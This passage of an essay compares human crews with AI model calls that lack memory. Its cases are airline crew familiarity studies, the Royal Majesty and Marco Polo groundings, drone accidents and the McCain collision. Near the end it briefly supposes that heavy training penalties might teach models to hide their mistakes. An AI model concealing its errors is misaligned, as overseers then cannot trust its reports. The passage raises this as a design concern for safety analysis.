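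That result is striking, but the experiment was not designed to test familiarity. The researchers regrouped 20 crews by familiarity after seeing a surprising outcome, and they had not randomly assigned pilots to familiar and unfamiliar crews. Most of the familiar crews had also been flying a few hours earlier, while most of the others had not flown for days. Some of the difference could therefore come from recent practice rather than from knowing one's colleague. The experiment does show that the combined effects of a few days flying together can outweigh a good deal of tiredness when a flight goes wrong.

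### First flights in the accident records

The NTSB looked for the same effect in real accidents. For 16 of the 37 accidents, investigators had recorded whether the captain and first officer were on their first flight together, and for 15, whether it was their first day together. For comparison, the Board needed to know how common first flights and first days are in ordinary flying, so it asked four airlines how long crews stayed together on average during one month of 1993. If a typical pairing lasts n flights, about 1/n of all flights are a crew's first.

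| | Accidents with a known answer | Estimated share of ordinary flying | Share if all the unknown cases were familiar crews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First flight together | 7 of 16 (44%) | 2.8% to 10.5% at four airlines | 7 of 37 (19%) |
| First day together | 11 of 15 (73%) | 6.8% and 30.3% at two airlines | 11 of 37 (30%) |

Taken at face value, the difference is too large to be luck. Even if 10.5 per cent of all flights were first flights, the chance of seven or more among 16 accidents would be below one in a thousand. The chance of seeing at least as many first-day accidents as were recorded would also be below one in a thousand, even if the higher estimate of 30.3 per cent applied everywhere.

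Because some information is missing, the known cases would exaggerate the effect if investigators were more likely to record that a crew was new when it seemed to matter. The last column of the table shows the extreme case, in which first flights are still more common than expected but first days are not. The true figures probably lie between the extreme case and the known cases. The estimates for ordinary flying are also rough, because they come from four airlines in a single month after the period of the accidents.

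*Characteristics of Pilots Involved in U.S. Air Carrier Accidents*, by Boss, Depperschmidt and colleagues, covers 50 major accidents between 1991 and 2010, including 16 for which investigators did not blame the pilots. Of the 46 crews whose day of the trip was known, 25 were on their first day of that trip together. Of 24 crews, 11 had never flown together before the trip. Boss and colleagues conclude that accident rates were higher among less familiar crews, but they had no figures for ordinary flights, so they couldn't calculate a rate.

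Their more useful test compares the accidents that investigators blamed on pilots with the rest. If unfamiliarity leads to pilot error, first days should be more common among the accidents blamed on pilots. Boss and colleagues found practically no difference. The share of first days among accidents that the pilots didn't cause should also be close to their share among ordinary flights, which suggests that first days were much more common in this period than the NTSB had estimated. This is weak evidence, because there were at most 16 such accidents. The two studies also define first days differently. Boss and colleagues count the first day of any new trip, even for pilots who have flown together before, so half the days on a two-day trip are first days.

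According to Schrage, NASA researchers observed that three of the worst accidents of the era involved crews paired for the first time: a stall in icy conditions, an aborted takeoff that ended in the water, and a runway collision in fog. The last appears to be the 1990 collision at Detroit, when a DC-9 taxied onto a runway that another aircraft was using for takeoff. The NTSB blamed it partly on a "virtual reversal of roles" between the DC-9's two pilots. Fixed duties are supposed to let strangers work together, but these pilots did not keep to theirs. Individual accidents are hard to interpret, though, because new crews are common enough that some will appear in any list of the worst accidents.

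### Crews who know each other too well

At least one experiment found the opposite effect. Barker and colleagues compared 17 crews of US Air Force tankers, aircraft that refuel others in flight. Nine were fixed crews, whose members the Air Force keeps together indefinitely, and eight were together only for a short time. All flew the same simulated mission, which included an emergency. The fixed crews made more minor errors, averaging 4.4 per mission compared with 2.6 for the other crews. The two groups did not differ in major errors or in trained observers' ratings of how well they worked together.

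Barker and colleagues suggest that performance may decline when crew members become too familiar. They may stop checking what a trusted colleague does, although the experiment didn't test this explanation. The result doesn't directly contradict the NASA study, whose familiar crews had typically spent three days together, while fixed crews may spend far longer. A few days may be enough to learn a colleague's habits, and complacency may set in later. But the two experiments were small and used different aircraft, tasks and kinds of pilot, and their results differ on which errors familiarity affects, so they are weak evidence for any particular relationship between familiarity and performance.

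### Which kinds of memory a crew can do without

Crews can move much of their memory of the present task into objects. Someone has to prepare these objects in advance and check that they match the aircraft, since a wrong card misleads both pilots equally. A stateless model call could read a card as well as a pilot can, but the speed bugs hold only what a designer expected the crew to need. Hutchins suggests that pilots decide how many extra checks to make partly by their sense of whether things are going well, which no dial shows. No one in these studies lost their memory of the task, either. The pilots stayed in their seats for the whole flight, unlike the programmers who later took over one another's unfinished work every few minutes.

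Knowledge of the trade is the only kind of memory that all of these crews had. The card is useless to someone who doesn't know what the bugs mean, and strangers can work together only because each has learned the same routine. Some of the effects that seem to come from unfamiliarity between crew members may also be due to inexperience. More than half of the first officers in the accidents the NTSB studied were in their first year in that position, and a new first officer has flown with few captains. The Flight Safety Foundation's *When A Rejected Takeoff Goes Bad* (1991) describes a runway overrun that killed two of 57 passengers, and treats the pairing of two relatively inexperienced pilots as the first in the chain of events that led to the accident.

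It is less clear how much further experience helps once a pilot is qualified. Another Flight Safety Foundation article reports that some studies found a significant effect of experience on performance and others found little connection, though many of them included private pilots or pilots from smaller airlines. All airline pilots have passed the same kinds of tests, so comparisons among them can't show what would happen without the training.

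Crews can mostly do without memory of colleagues. US airlines made more than 139 million flights between 1991 and 2010, and Boss and colleagues counted 50 major accidents in that period. If only 2.8 per cent of those flights were crews' first flights together, the lowest of the NTSB's estimates, there were almost four million first flights. Even if all 50 accidents had happened on first flights, that would be one accident in about 78,000 first flights. Common training, fixed duties and spoken cross-checks evidently replace most of what two pilots would otherwise have to learn about each other.

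Not having worked together seems to matter mainly when a flight departs from the routine, as in NASA's simulator, but it may also slow a team down. *Team members' reflections in debriefings after simulated robot-assisted surgery* cites a study in which operations took 40 minutes less when the surgeon had worked with the same team at least 40 times than when they had never worked together. A model that calls a copy of itself is in much the same position as a newly paired pilot. If its work is as predictable as a normal landing, good procedures could probably make up for the lack of shared experience. An unfamiliar emergency would be harder. In one experiment with trained crews that Foushee describes, captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated during the final approach, and about a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground because nobody took over.

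## The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On the evening of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground on a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people on board. Its officers believed they were in a shipping lane 17 miles away. No one was injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The officers remembered the voyage, had assigned duties, and would have shared the danger if the ship had sunk. But they did not know that the position on their displays had been only an estimate for the 33 hours before the grounding. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the problem began with a loose cable.

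### How the ship lost its position

The Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston just after noon on 9 June. An autopilot took the ship's position from a GPS receiver and steered along a programmed route, correcting for wind and current. A second receiver determined the position using Loran-C, a system of radio stations on land. At about 12:30 the navigator compared the two positions and found them within about a mile of each other, which was normal near Bermuda.

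At 12:52 the GPS signal failed. The antenna cable had come away from its connector on the roof of the bridge, where it ran unprotected and people sometimes walked. The signal returned briefly at 13:09 and failed for good at about 13:12. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, as its designers intended, and estimated the ship's position from speed and heading without correcting for wind or current.

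The receiver gave several warnings. It chirped for one second and showed "SOL" and "DR" in small letters on its screen, but the receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officers usually sat. It could have set off a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected one. It also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot did not read the mark. Raytheon, which made the receiver, assumed that other equipment would check for it. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, assumed that a GPS receiver without satellites would send blank fields or an unchanging position. The autopilot therefore treated the estimate as a measurement.

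### Half a knot for 33 hours

The wind blew from the east-northeast and pushed the ship west-southwest, almost exactly at right angles to its course. The ship therefore kept roughly to its timetable while it slid sideways off its route. The average rate was

17 nautical miles ÷ 33.2 hours ≈ 0.51 knots

The NTSB estimated that the wind could have produced a current of 0.32 knots, and the wind on the ship's tall superstructure added to the drift. If the drift was steady, the error grew like this:

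| Time | Hours of drift | Miles off the route | What was happening on the bridge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15:00, 9 June | 1.8 | 0.9 | The error is still no larger than the usual gap between GPS and Loran-C |
| 12:00, 10 June | 22.8 | 11.7 | The navigator plots the ship on its route |
| 17:00 | 27.8 | 14.2 | The chief officer plots the ship on its route |
| 19:20 | 30.1 | 15.4 | The chief officer passes what he takes for the first buoy of the lane |
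| 22:25 | 33.2 | 17.0 | The ship runs aground |

The drift was probably fairly steady. Fishermen saw the ship about 16 miles west of the shipping lanes at around 20:42, and the same calculation gives 16.1 miles for that time.

At the ship's average speed of nearly 19 knots, a sideways drift of half a knot changes its path by only about one and a half degrees, which nobody can see in the open ocean. Each hourly position agreed with the one before because the receiver calculated both the same way. On the Palau, such a drift would have moved the ship about 47 metres in the three minutes between fixes, and new bearings would then have removed the error. Dead reckoning works well over intervals this short, but on the Royal Majesty no new measurement entered the calculation, so the small errors kept adding up.

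### Why the checks failed

Several apparent checks relied on the faulty position. The master required his officers to plot the ship on a paper chart every hour, but they copied the position from the GPS receiver. The map on the radar screen used the same data. The autopilot did its own dead reckoning, and an alarm sounded if the result differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. But once the receiver was dead reckoning too, both calculations used the same compass and speed, so they agreed. Similarly, the pilots' two airspeed dials agree when both pilots have read the same wrong speed card.

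The officers' experience made them trust this alarm. In earlier months the GPS signal had often become unreliable for a few minutes. The map jumped around the screen each time, and the alarm usually sounded, so the officers came to expect that a GPS fault would be obvious. They had also seen "SOL" and "DR" many times, and the NTSB suggested that they had perhaps learned to pay little attention to these abbreviations.

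The Loran-C receiver was independent of GPS, and it showed the correct position when the ship ran aground. The chief officer testified that he had compared the GPS and Loran-C positions at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. By then they should have differed by more than 14 miles, and the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking them. The second officer treated Loran-C as a backup for when GPS failed, so he would have consulted it only if he already knew that something was wrong.

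The depth of the water was another independent source of information. The officers said they normally set the depth alarm to sound when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel. Investigators found it set to zero, the setting used in port to keep it from sounding continuously. With the usual setting, it could have warned the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. He could also have displayed the depth on the console by pressing a button.

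The master expected the ship to pass two buoys, BA and BB, and asked about them five times that evening. At 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target when and where he expected BA, but glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing the buoy. He told the master that the ship had passed BA and that he had detected it on radar. The master did not ask whether he had seen it by eye.

The target was probably another buoy, AR, which lay 15 miles from BA on a bearing of 248 degrees. The NTSB thought the match was probably a coincidence. The ship had by then drifted about 15 miles from its supposed position in almost the same direction, so AR was about where BA should have been, as seen from the ship. The false position therefore fitted the evidence, just as three bearings can still meet at a point despite a compass error.

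The second officer took over at 20:00 and never saw the BB buoy, but when the master asked, he said he had. He later said he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. The lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, and shortly after 22:10, blue and white water straight ahead. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, about 30 miles from the lane and not normally visible from it. The second officer acknowledged each report but took no action. He had also reduced his radar's range from 12 miles to 6. The 12-mile setting would have shown the island.

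Even a warning from outside the ship had no effect. The crews of two fishing boats noticed the liner in waters that such ships did not normally use, and one fisherman told another in Portuguese that it was "very wrong". They called the "cruise boat" by radio in English and gave its position, but nobody answered. The NTSB considered this reasonable, partly because the calls did not sound urgent and partly because the position was about 17 miles from where the second officer thought he was. The warning seemed to be meant for another ship, although the position was correct.

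### Having physical feedback and using it

The crew always had access to evidence from the physical world. The lookouts could see lights and the radar could detect buoys, but the officers used the GPS position to interpret this evidence when they should have used the evidence to test the position. The chief officer took a radar target for BA because GPS had led him to expect BA there. The second officer blamed the radar for a missing buoy because GPS showed the ship on its route. The officers stayed equally confident in the position whether or not a buoy appeared. An observation works as a check only if some possible result would make the observer doubt the estimate and act on that doubt.

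On the Palau, plotting a three-line fix also checked it, because the plotter could see how well the lines met. An officer on the Royal Majesty could plot a position every hour without comparing it with anything. Cross-checking was extra work, and years of accurate GPS positions gave the officers little reason to do it. A procedure is more reliable if it includes the comparison even when nobody suspects an error. A proof checker, for example, tests every step whether or not the author has doubts.

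The other advantages of a crew gave little protection. Shared danger can't make people respond to a threat they don't know about. The roles worked up to a point, because the lookouts reported what they saw and the master kept asking questions. But the reports and the questions both went to the second officer, who did not tell the master about the lights and reported a buoy he had not seen. He had joined the ship only six weeks earlier, and the company's training had given him little experience with equipment failures.

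This was one accident, so it can't show how often crews notice such faults. The ship's officers had regularly dealt with the noisier GPS faults. But it shows that people with several independent sources of information can ignore all of them for more than a day.

### Later groundings

In 1997 the NTSB recommended that bridge systems compare positions from several independent receivers and alert the crew to any large difference. Since then, satellite positioning has also become vulnerable to spoofing, in which someone transmits false signals that a receiver takes for real ones. The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea on 10 May 2025, a day after a British maritime authority had passed on reports of GPS interference there, according to gCaptain. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* cites several analyses that attribute the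 grounding to spoofing, though the owner had not confirmed this. These accounts do not show which other checks the crew made.

An official investigation of another ship gives a better idea of whether practice has changed. *MARCO POLO* (2025), a report by Sweden's accident investigation authority (SHK), describes a ferry that went off course in October 2023 because of a software fault in a GPS receiver. At 02:00 the receiver's date jumped back to 2004, and the electronic chart rejected its signal and switched to dead reckoning.

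This time alarms sounded repeatedly for about ten minutes, but they began just as one officer was handing over to another. The departing officer knew that the GPS receiver had lost its position and assumed that his colleague knew too. The bridge crew acknowledged the alarms and carried on. A second GPS receiver was working correctly, but someone had to select it with a switch at the chart table. The depth sounder was off, and the crew made little use of the radar, even though fog hid the coast.

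At 05:13 the ferry struck a shoal, shook for about 20 seconds and slowed from 17 knots to 9. The chart showed deep water, so the crew looked for another explanation and continued. Eleven minutes later the ferry ran aground again and stopped. The master concluded that it had lost propulsion and was drifting. SHK found that the crew had relied on a single method of navigation, the same failing as on the Royal Majesty 28 years earlier. The company later fitted receivers that switch over automatically when one fails.

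Other crews have also failed to use visible evidence. In May 2025 the bulk carrier Meshka ran aground between Sweden and Denmark in good visibility. Its electronic chart lacked detail, and SHK (2026) found that the crew passed several buoys without noticing that they were missing from the chart.

In 2022 a local pilot intervened at the last minute to keep the bulk carrier Rosco Poplar from running aground in a narrow channel through the Great Barrier Reef, according to The Maritime Executive's *Overreliance on GPS Nearly Caused Grounding in Great Barrier Reef* (2024). A faulty GPS unit had put the ship in the wrong place on all its displays as it entered the channel. The pilot was making his 1,685th passage there, and his detailed memory of the place gave him something to compare with the displays.

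### What a call given only text lacks

A defender of crews could reply that the officers of the Royal Majesty could still look for themselves, which a model given only text can't do. When the ship veered unexpectedly at 22:20, the master ran to the bridge, turned on the second radar and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. He ordered a hard turn, but the ship grounded before the helmsman could respond. A model that receives only a GPS position and a planned route can't make such a check, even if it flags the position as doubtful. The difference matters most when nobody foresaw the fault, because a person on the spot can choose to make an observation that no designer thought to provide.

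For most of the voyage, no land was in sight to take bearings on. The best check was the Loran-C position. Because it was just a pair of numbers, someone could have written it into a model's input, and a short program could have compared it with the GPS position. The NTSB concluded that an alarm based on this comparison might have prevented the accident. A call given only text can therefore have an outside check if someone supplies a measurement independent of the estimate being tested.

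The Marco Polo shows how much this independence can matter. An hour after the second grounding, the master telephoned the Swedish rescue centre and reported that his ship was drifting. The operator could not see the ship, but could see its recorded track, which came from the working GPS receiver. The track ended on a shoal, and the operator told the master that he appeared to be aground. The ship was stationary and taking in water, but the master replied that his chart showed a depth of 30 metres.

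## Pilots who are not on board

Drone pilots have training, assigned duties and a memory of the flight, much as airline pilots do, but they are not on board if the aircraft crashes. They may know that something is wrong and still be safe. This makes them a different test case from the officers of the Royal Majesty, who were in danger without knowing it.

Most of the evidence concerns two American military aircraft, the MQ-1 Predator and its larger successor, the MQ-9 Reaper, also called the Predator B. A pilot and a sensor operator, who controls the camera, sit side by side in a ground station. On a long mission, one crew near the runway handles the takeoff and then passes control to another crew, who fly the aircraft by satellite and may be on another continent. They can't hear the engine, feel the aircraft move or look out of a window, and that alone could cause accidents.

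### Do pilots take more risks when they are safe?

Joslin, a professor of aeronautics, writes about remote pilots in *Remote control* because the aviation industry is considering airliners with one pilot on board and a second on the ground, who would take over in an emergency. Passengers' lives could then depend on someone a crash would not hurt. Joslin finds a "somewhat laissez-faire and disconnected attitude" among remote pilots in accident reports, and quotes recordings from military crashes, including one in which a crew member says, "Okay, interesting. We are falling out of the sky."

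Such remarks are weak evidence of carelessness. They come from a handful of crashes, there are no recordings from ordinary cockpits to compare them with, and people can sound casual while working hard. Joslin also reports that remote pilots manoeuvre less aggressively when the ground station reproduces the aircraft's motion, and attributes this to a sense of shared fate. But the motion puts the pilot in no more danger, and it also gives the pilot information about what the aircraft is doing, which could explain the change. A better experiment would keep the displays and the motion the same and vary only the consequences of a crash for the pilot.

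Jaussi and Hoffmann (2018), in *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents, Including Causation and Rates*, describe a decision that the crew's own safety may have influenced. In March 2013 a crew in North Dakota was flying a Predator over Afghanistan as a storm approached. They had been advised to leave the area at 10:00, but a nearby base expected an attack, so they agreed to stay up to half an hour longer. Lightning struck the ground within 10 nautical miles at 09:56. The crew turned away at 10:28, and the aircraft flew into cloud seven minutes later. Official investigators concluded that lightning had damaged its electronics, and they found no human factors behind the accident. A pilot on board might have left sooner, but risking an empty aircraft to protect the people at the base may have been the right choice.

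Other crews have worked hard to save an aircraft whose crash could not hurt them. In August 2025, a crew in South Dakota lost an MQ-9 over the Middle East on its first flight after a complete engine change, according to the US Air Force's *Abbreviated Accident Investigation*. *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East* (White, 2026) appears to describe the same accident. The crew flew the aircraft without power for nearly ten minutes before a forced landing.

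Remote pilots' own accounts are mixed. Hobbs, Cardoza and Null (2016), in *The Cognitive Challenges of Flying a Remotely Piloted Aircraft*, collected 90 incidents from 23 pilots who volunteered for group interviews. They sorted the problems into twelve kinds, such as trouble with the radio link, confusing controls and missing sensory information. Indifference was not among them, but pilots might not admit to it, and the researchers asked about hazards and errors rather than motives. One pilot complained of too much concern, saying that when something went wrong there were "multiple people who have a sense of responsibility for the aircraft", and many of them ran to the control station.

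Another pilot was more willing to take a risk. A drone that loses its radio link for longer than a set time starts a programmed procedure, such as flying home. This pilot's drone kept turning back during short interruptions and wasting fuel, so the pilot set the timer to almost the length of the mission. This disabled the protection for most of the flight. The pilot's physical safety may not explain the choice, since the crew of the Marco Polo also dismissed repeated alarms while on board their ship.

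In *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, Hobbs lists the effect of shared fate on decisions among the unanswered research questions. Hobbs also describes a case in which shared fate could be a disadvantage. A pilot on board tries to save the aircraft and the people in it. When a drone fails, the people at risk are on the ground or in other aircraft, and the safest decision may be to deliberately crash the drone in an empty place. Before flying a drone over wildfires in 2007, NASA chose more than 280 emergency sites that the drone could glide to if its engine failed.

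### Accident rates

Drones have crashed much more often than crewed aircraft. Hobbs reports that in the early 2000s some types of drone had accident rates 30 to 300 times those of private and other non-airline civil flying. In 2015 the US Air Force lost 4.0 MQ-9s in accidents per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 0.41 crewed aircraft. Hobbs considers counts of destroyed aircraft more reliable than other accident figures because they are less affected by under-reporting and differing definitions.

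The later official figures mostly count Class A accidents, which include those that cause death, permanent total disability or very expensive damage, as well as those that destroy aircraft. In the table, the 2011 figure comes from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft, Safer Every Day*, the 2016 and 2023 figures from Air Force Times (2024), and the 2021 figures from an earlier Air Force Times article. All are for US fiscal years, which end in September.

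| Year | Accidents counted | Drones, per 100,000 hours | Crewed aircraft, per 100,000 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2011 | Class A | 3.8 | – |
| 2015 | Aircraft destroyed | 4.0 (MQ-9 only) | 0.41 |
| 2016 | Class A | 3.58 | – |
| 2021 | Class A | 1.96 | 0.94 |
| 2023 | Class A | 2.91 | 1.18 |
| 2023 | Aircraft destroyed (estimate) | about 1.9 | 0.2 to 0.3 |

The estimate in the last row allows a comparison of 2023 with 2015. The Air Force had nine Class A drone accidents in 2023, a rate of 2.91 per 100,000 hours, which implies about 309,000 hours of drone flying. It lost six MQ-9s, or about 1.9 per 100,000 hours. It lost ten aircraft of all kinds, or 0.58 per 100,000 hours, which implies 1.72 million hours in total. Crewed aircraft therefore flew about 1.4 million hours, and three or four were lost. The drone loss rate had roughly halved since 2015, but crewed aircraft had also become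 safer, so the ratio of drone to crewed loss rates only fell from about ten to between seven and nine. With so few losses in a year, chance could explain some of this change.

More recent figures are incomplete. *A $13 Million Military Drone Was Lost in the Mediterranean Sea* (2025) reports seven Class A drone accidents for 2024 and three for 2025 up to August. If drones still flew about 300,000 hours a year, the 2024 rate was about 2.3 per 100,000 hours. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents*, the Air Force as a whole had its fewest Class A accidents in a decade in 2025, and preliminary figures up to late May 2026 showed the lowest rate of the decade. Those Air Force figures do not separate drones from crewed aircraft.

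The pilots were on the ground the whole time, so a change in their personal danger can't explain the fall in drone accidents. An Air Force safety engineer credited the improvement up to 2011 to design and re-engineering. If the causes of accidents add up, shared fate can explain at most the gap that remained in 2023, about 1.6 or 1.7 losses per 100,000 hours, less than half the gap in 2015. But the causes may multiply instead. An inattentive pilot does more harm at a badly designed console, so a better console would also reduce the effect of inattention. The fall in accidents shows that drones can become much safer without putting anyone in danger, though danger may still have an effect.

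New aircraft also tend to crash more often, whether or not the pilot is on board. In the five years to 2005, the Air Force lost 14.2 Predators per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 1.6 A-10 attack jets. Jaussi and Hoffmann point out that Predators had flown about 140,000 hours by then, while A-10s had flown more than 4 million. They cite a 2008 study that found the Predator's accident rate similar to that of the F-16, a fighter with its pilot on board, in the F-16's early years. Fighters do fly more demanding missions, however.

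### What else changes when the pilot leaves the cockpit

Drones often have parts that no aviation authority has certified, and they have fewer backup systems. The MQ-9 in the Mediterranean crashed after its propeller came off. The investigation found that a retaining ring had a history of wear and failure, and that the aircraft was about halfway to the 3,000 flight hours at which mechanics would have replaced the ring. Williams (2004), in *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*, found human factors in 21 to 68 per cent of accidents, depending on the type of drone. For most types, mechanical or electrical failure was a more common cause.

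Poor equipment can't fully explain why drones are lost more often than crewed aircraft. Jaussi and Hoffmann cite an analysis that found human error in 42 per cent of 52 serious Predator and Reaper accidents, and Williams gives estimates of 70 to 80 per cent for crewed aircraft. If those shares applied to the losses of 2015, human error contributed to about 1.7 MQ-9 losses and 0.3 crewed aircraft losses per 100,000 flight hours. Drone crews' mistakes therefore seem to have contributed to losses about five times as often as those of crews on board, but the drone crews' freedom from physical danger is only one of several possible reasons.

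Over a satellite link, a remote pilot may wait a second or more to see the effect of a command, and even a tenth of a second's delay can make a moving target harder to follow. The controls can also lead to mistakes. One drone pilot, hurrying to lower the landing gear, shut down the engine instead because the two switches were next to each other. On another drone, someone put a manual down on a keyboard and accidentally armed the function for deliberately crashing the aircraft. The operator saw the countdown in time to stop it.

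The loss of physical sensation can also turn a small misunderstanding into a crash. A pilot on board can often feel a stall coming through changes in sound, vibration and movement, but a remote pilot cannot. In June 2016 a crew took over an MQ-9 in Nevada at 8,500 feet without realising that the autopilot's minimum altitude was 9,000. When the aircraft began to climb, the pilot suspected a malfunction and gave a command that switched off both the autopilot and the automatic stall protection. The pilot then returned to the handover checklist and missed the stall warnings. The sensor operator recognised the stall and said so, but the pilot did not carry out the recovery procedure, and the aircraft crashed.

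Taranto (2013), in *A Human Factors Analysis of USAF Remotely Piloted Aircraft Mishaps*, tried to separate the effect of the ground station from the effect of the aircraft. Predators and Reapers fly differently, but their crews used the same ground station. In 88 accidents involving human error, crews of both aircraft made much the same types of error. Taranto concludes that standards for human performance should depend on the station rather than the aircraft. But the comparison can't separate the effect of the station from the effect of shared fate, because neither aircraft had its pilot on board.

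### The 2006 Predator B crash

On 25 April 2006, a Predator B on a night patrol of the Mexican border crashed near Nogales, Arizona. In *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, Carrigan, Long and colleagues trace the accident to a lever that had different functions on two almost identical consoles.

| Lever position | Pilot's console | Camera operator's console |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forward | Fuel flows to the engine | The camera's iris opens |
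| Middle | The engine stops | The iris locks |
| Back | The propeller blades turn to reduce drag | The iris narrows |

Shortly after the pilot took over, the console's display froze. The pilot switched control to the camera operator's console, which was a normal response, but skipped the checklist, which required matching the levers on the two consoles first. The camera operator had left the lever in the middle to lock the camera's iris. When the pilot's controls moved to that console, the lever's middle position cut off the fuel.

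The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing height but not that the engine had stopped. Drones of this type had a programmed route to follow if they lost contact, so the pilot shut down the ground transmitter, expecting the aircraft to climb and circle, which it could not do without an engine. The aircraft also disconnected its satellite link to save its battery, and the automatic engine restart could not work without that link.

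The people who should have caught the mistake were not doing their jobs. The camera operator left the ground station during the switch, although the checklist required both operators to stay in their seats. A technician should have acted as co-pilot but didn't. The pilot had missed 5 of the 32 required training events and was allowed to fly only with an instructor present, but the instructor was out of the room. When the pilot called by mobile phone, the instructor came in and quickly saw that the controls were in the wrong position, but by then nobody could restore contact.

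The pilot's memory of past flying may even have made the mistake more likely, because most of the pilot's drone experience was on the earlier Predator, whose levers did not have to match. No simulator was available for practising emergencies on the newer aircraft.

Some of these failures could hardly happen in a cockpit. A pilot on board would probably have heard the engine stop, and an instructor can't leave an aircraft in flight. But airline pilots also skipped checklists before several of the takeoff accidents that the NTSB studied, even though their own lives were at risk.

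Danger might have mattered more to the organisations that ran the flight. The consoles had frozen 16 times in the previous five months, and the border agency had no immediate plan to fix them. Carrigan and colleagues describe complacency about maintenance and training. Air Force Times notes that people often see drones as more expendable because they cost less and carry nobody. An agency might have been less willing to accept repeated display failures if its own pilots had been on board, but one crash can't establish that.

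### Fear, concern and consequences

Shared fate protects passengers only if the person at the controls wants to live. In March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately flew the plane into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The captain wanted to survive but could not get back in. Joslin suggests that someone on the ground, who would not have shared the passengers' fate, might have prevented the crash by disabling the controls on board and flying the aircraft remotely.

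Remote pilots have reasons to be careful even though they are not in physical danger. They may care about the people below, the troops they support or the aircraft, and a crash can damage their careers or expose them to legal action. The drone record therefore shows how people perform when they are physically safe but still have a stake in the result.

Serious consequences may also help people learn, even when nobody gets hurt. In *The more severe the merrier* (Keith, Horvath and Klamar, 2020), 216 students imagined making ordinary mistakes, such as noticing too late that an internship application lacked a document. In one version of the same mistake, the student could send the document later, and in another, the student had to postpone graduation. The students rated mistakes with severe consequences slightly more useful for learning, at 2.71 on a five-point scale compared with 2.42 for mild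 ones. In a second experiment, 121 adults with work experience also remembered the severe cases better after about half an hour, scoring 1.57 out of 4 compared with 1.23.

These effects are small and come from imagined mistakes, and Keith and colleagues did not measure whether anyone avoided the same error later. Participants prone to anxiety also rated the severe mistakes as less useful than calmer participants did. Some studies of organisations suggest that people learn most from moderate losses, because severe ones make them defensive.

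A model call has no body to injure and no licence or job to lose. It is less clear whether a model can care about a result as a person does, but a reliable system mainly needs the behaviour that such care produces. Training can reward a model for comparing two settings before it transfers control, or for stopping when its data have frozen. An instruction that lives are at stake can also indicate which mistakes matter most.

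Training can imitate professional consequences too. The random audits that Zhu describes would change the model's weights, so the model could act more carefully in later calls without remembering any penalty. Developers could also make the penalty larger when a mistake does more harm, but experiments by Keith and colleagues suggest that people tend to overlook a mistake when luck keeps it from doing harm. If the camera operator in Arizona had left the lever forward, the pilot could have skipped the checklist and flown on. Training that penalised only crashes would treat that flight as a success, while a check of the levers would catch the mistake whether or not the aircraft crashed. Heavy penalties may also teach people, and perhaps models, to hide their mistakes.

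## The John S. McCain collision and confidential incident reporting

In Arizona, a drone crashed after its pilot moved the controls to a console whose lever was in the wrong position. A transfer between consoles also led the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain to collide with a tanker on 21 August 2017, killing ten sailors and injuring 48. The destroyer's bridge crew had formal duties and, unlike the drone's pilot, faced the same danger as everyone on board. But for the last three minutes before the collision, their controls did not match their duties. The Navy later punished the captain, his second-in-command and the chief who had trained the crew. Civil aviation, by contrast, promises leniency for many honest mistakes if people report them.

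### Three minutes in the Singapore Strait

Before dawn, the McCain was entering the Singapore Strait, one of the world's busiest shipping lanes, and overtaking the tanker Alnic MC on its left. The helmsman was steering and controlling the engines from a touchscreen console. The captain saw him struggling to do both and ordered the lee helmsman, at the next station, to take over the engines.

Somebody moved the steering to the lee helm as well. The helmsman had been holding the rudder 1 to 4 degrees to the right to allow for the current. The transfer centred the rudder, so the ship began to turn left, towards the tanker. The helmsman could no longer steer and reported that the steering had failed, although it was working normally from the station beside him. The times and courses below come from the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*:

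| Time | Course | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 05:19 | 230° | The captain orders the lee helmsman to take over the engines |
| 05:20:39 | – | The lee helm takes control of the steering, and the rudder centres |
| 05:20:47 | – | The lee helm takes control of the left propeller |
| 05:21 | 229° | The helmsman reports a loss of steering, with the tanker about 580 yards away |
| 05:22:04 | 216° | The lee helm takes control of the right propeller |
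| 05:22:07 | – | The captain has ordered 10 knots, but only the left propeller slows |
| 05:22:45 | – | The second-in-command notices that the ship is slowing too little, and the captain orders 5 knots |
| 05:23:01 | 194° | Sailors at a backup station near the stern take control of the steering |
| 05:23:24 | 183° | The two propellers finally receive the same order |
| 05:23:27 | – | The helm has briefly regained control, but the stern station takes it again and the rudder swings left |
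| 05:23:44 | 177° | Right rudder stops the turn |
| 05:23:58 | – | The tanker's bow hits the destroyer's left side |

The lee helmsman had not linked the two throttles, so his first order to slow down affected only the left propeller. The right one kept its speed for more than a minute, and the turn quickened from about a quarter of a degree per second to half a degree. On a similar destroyer, investigators could see the propeller displays from almost anywhere on the bridge, but nobody on the McCain noticed that the two propellers were turning at different speeds.

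According to the NTSB's findings, reprinted in the boating magazine PassageMaker, an emergency button on the console would have restored the crew's control of the steering and probably prevented the collision, but nobody pressed it. Neither ship sounded the five short blasts that warn of danger or called the other by radio.

### Who was on the bridge

Soule, in *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, brings together what the Navy and the NTSB learned about the people on watch. Several of them were new to their roles or to the ship:

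| Role | Experience | What this person did not realise |
| --- | --- | --- |
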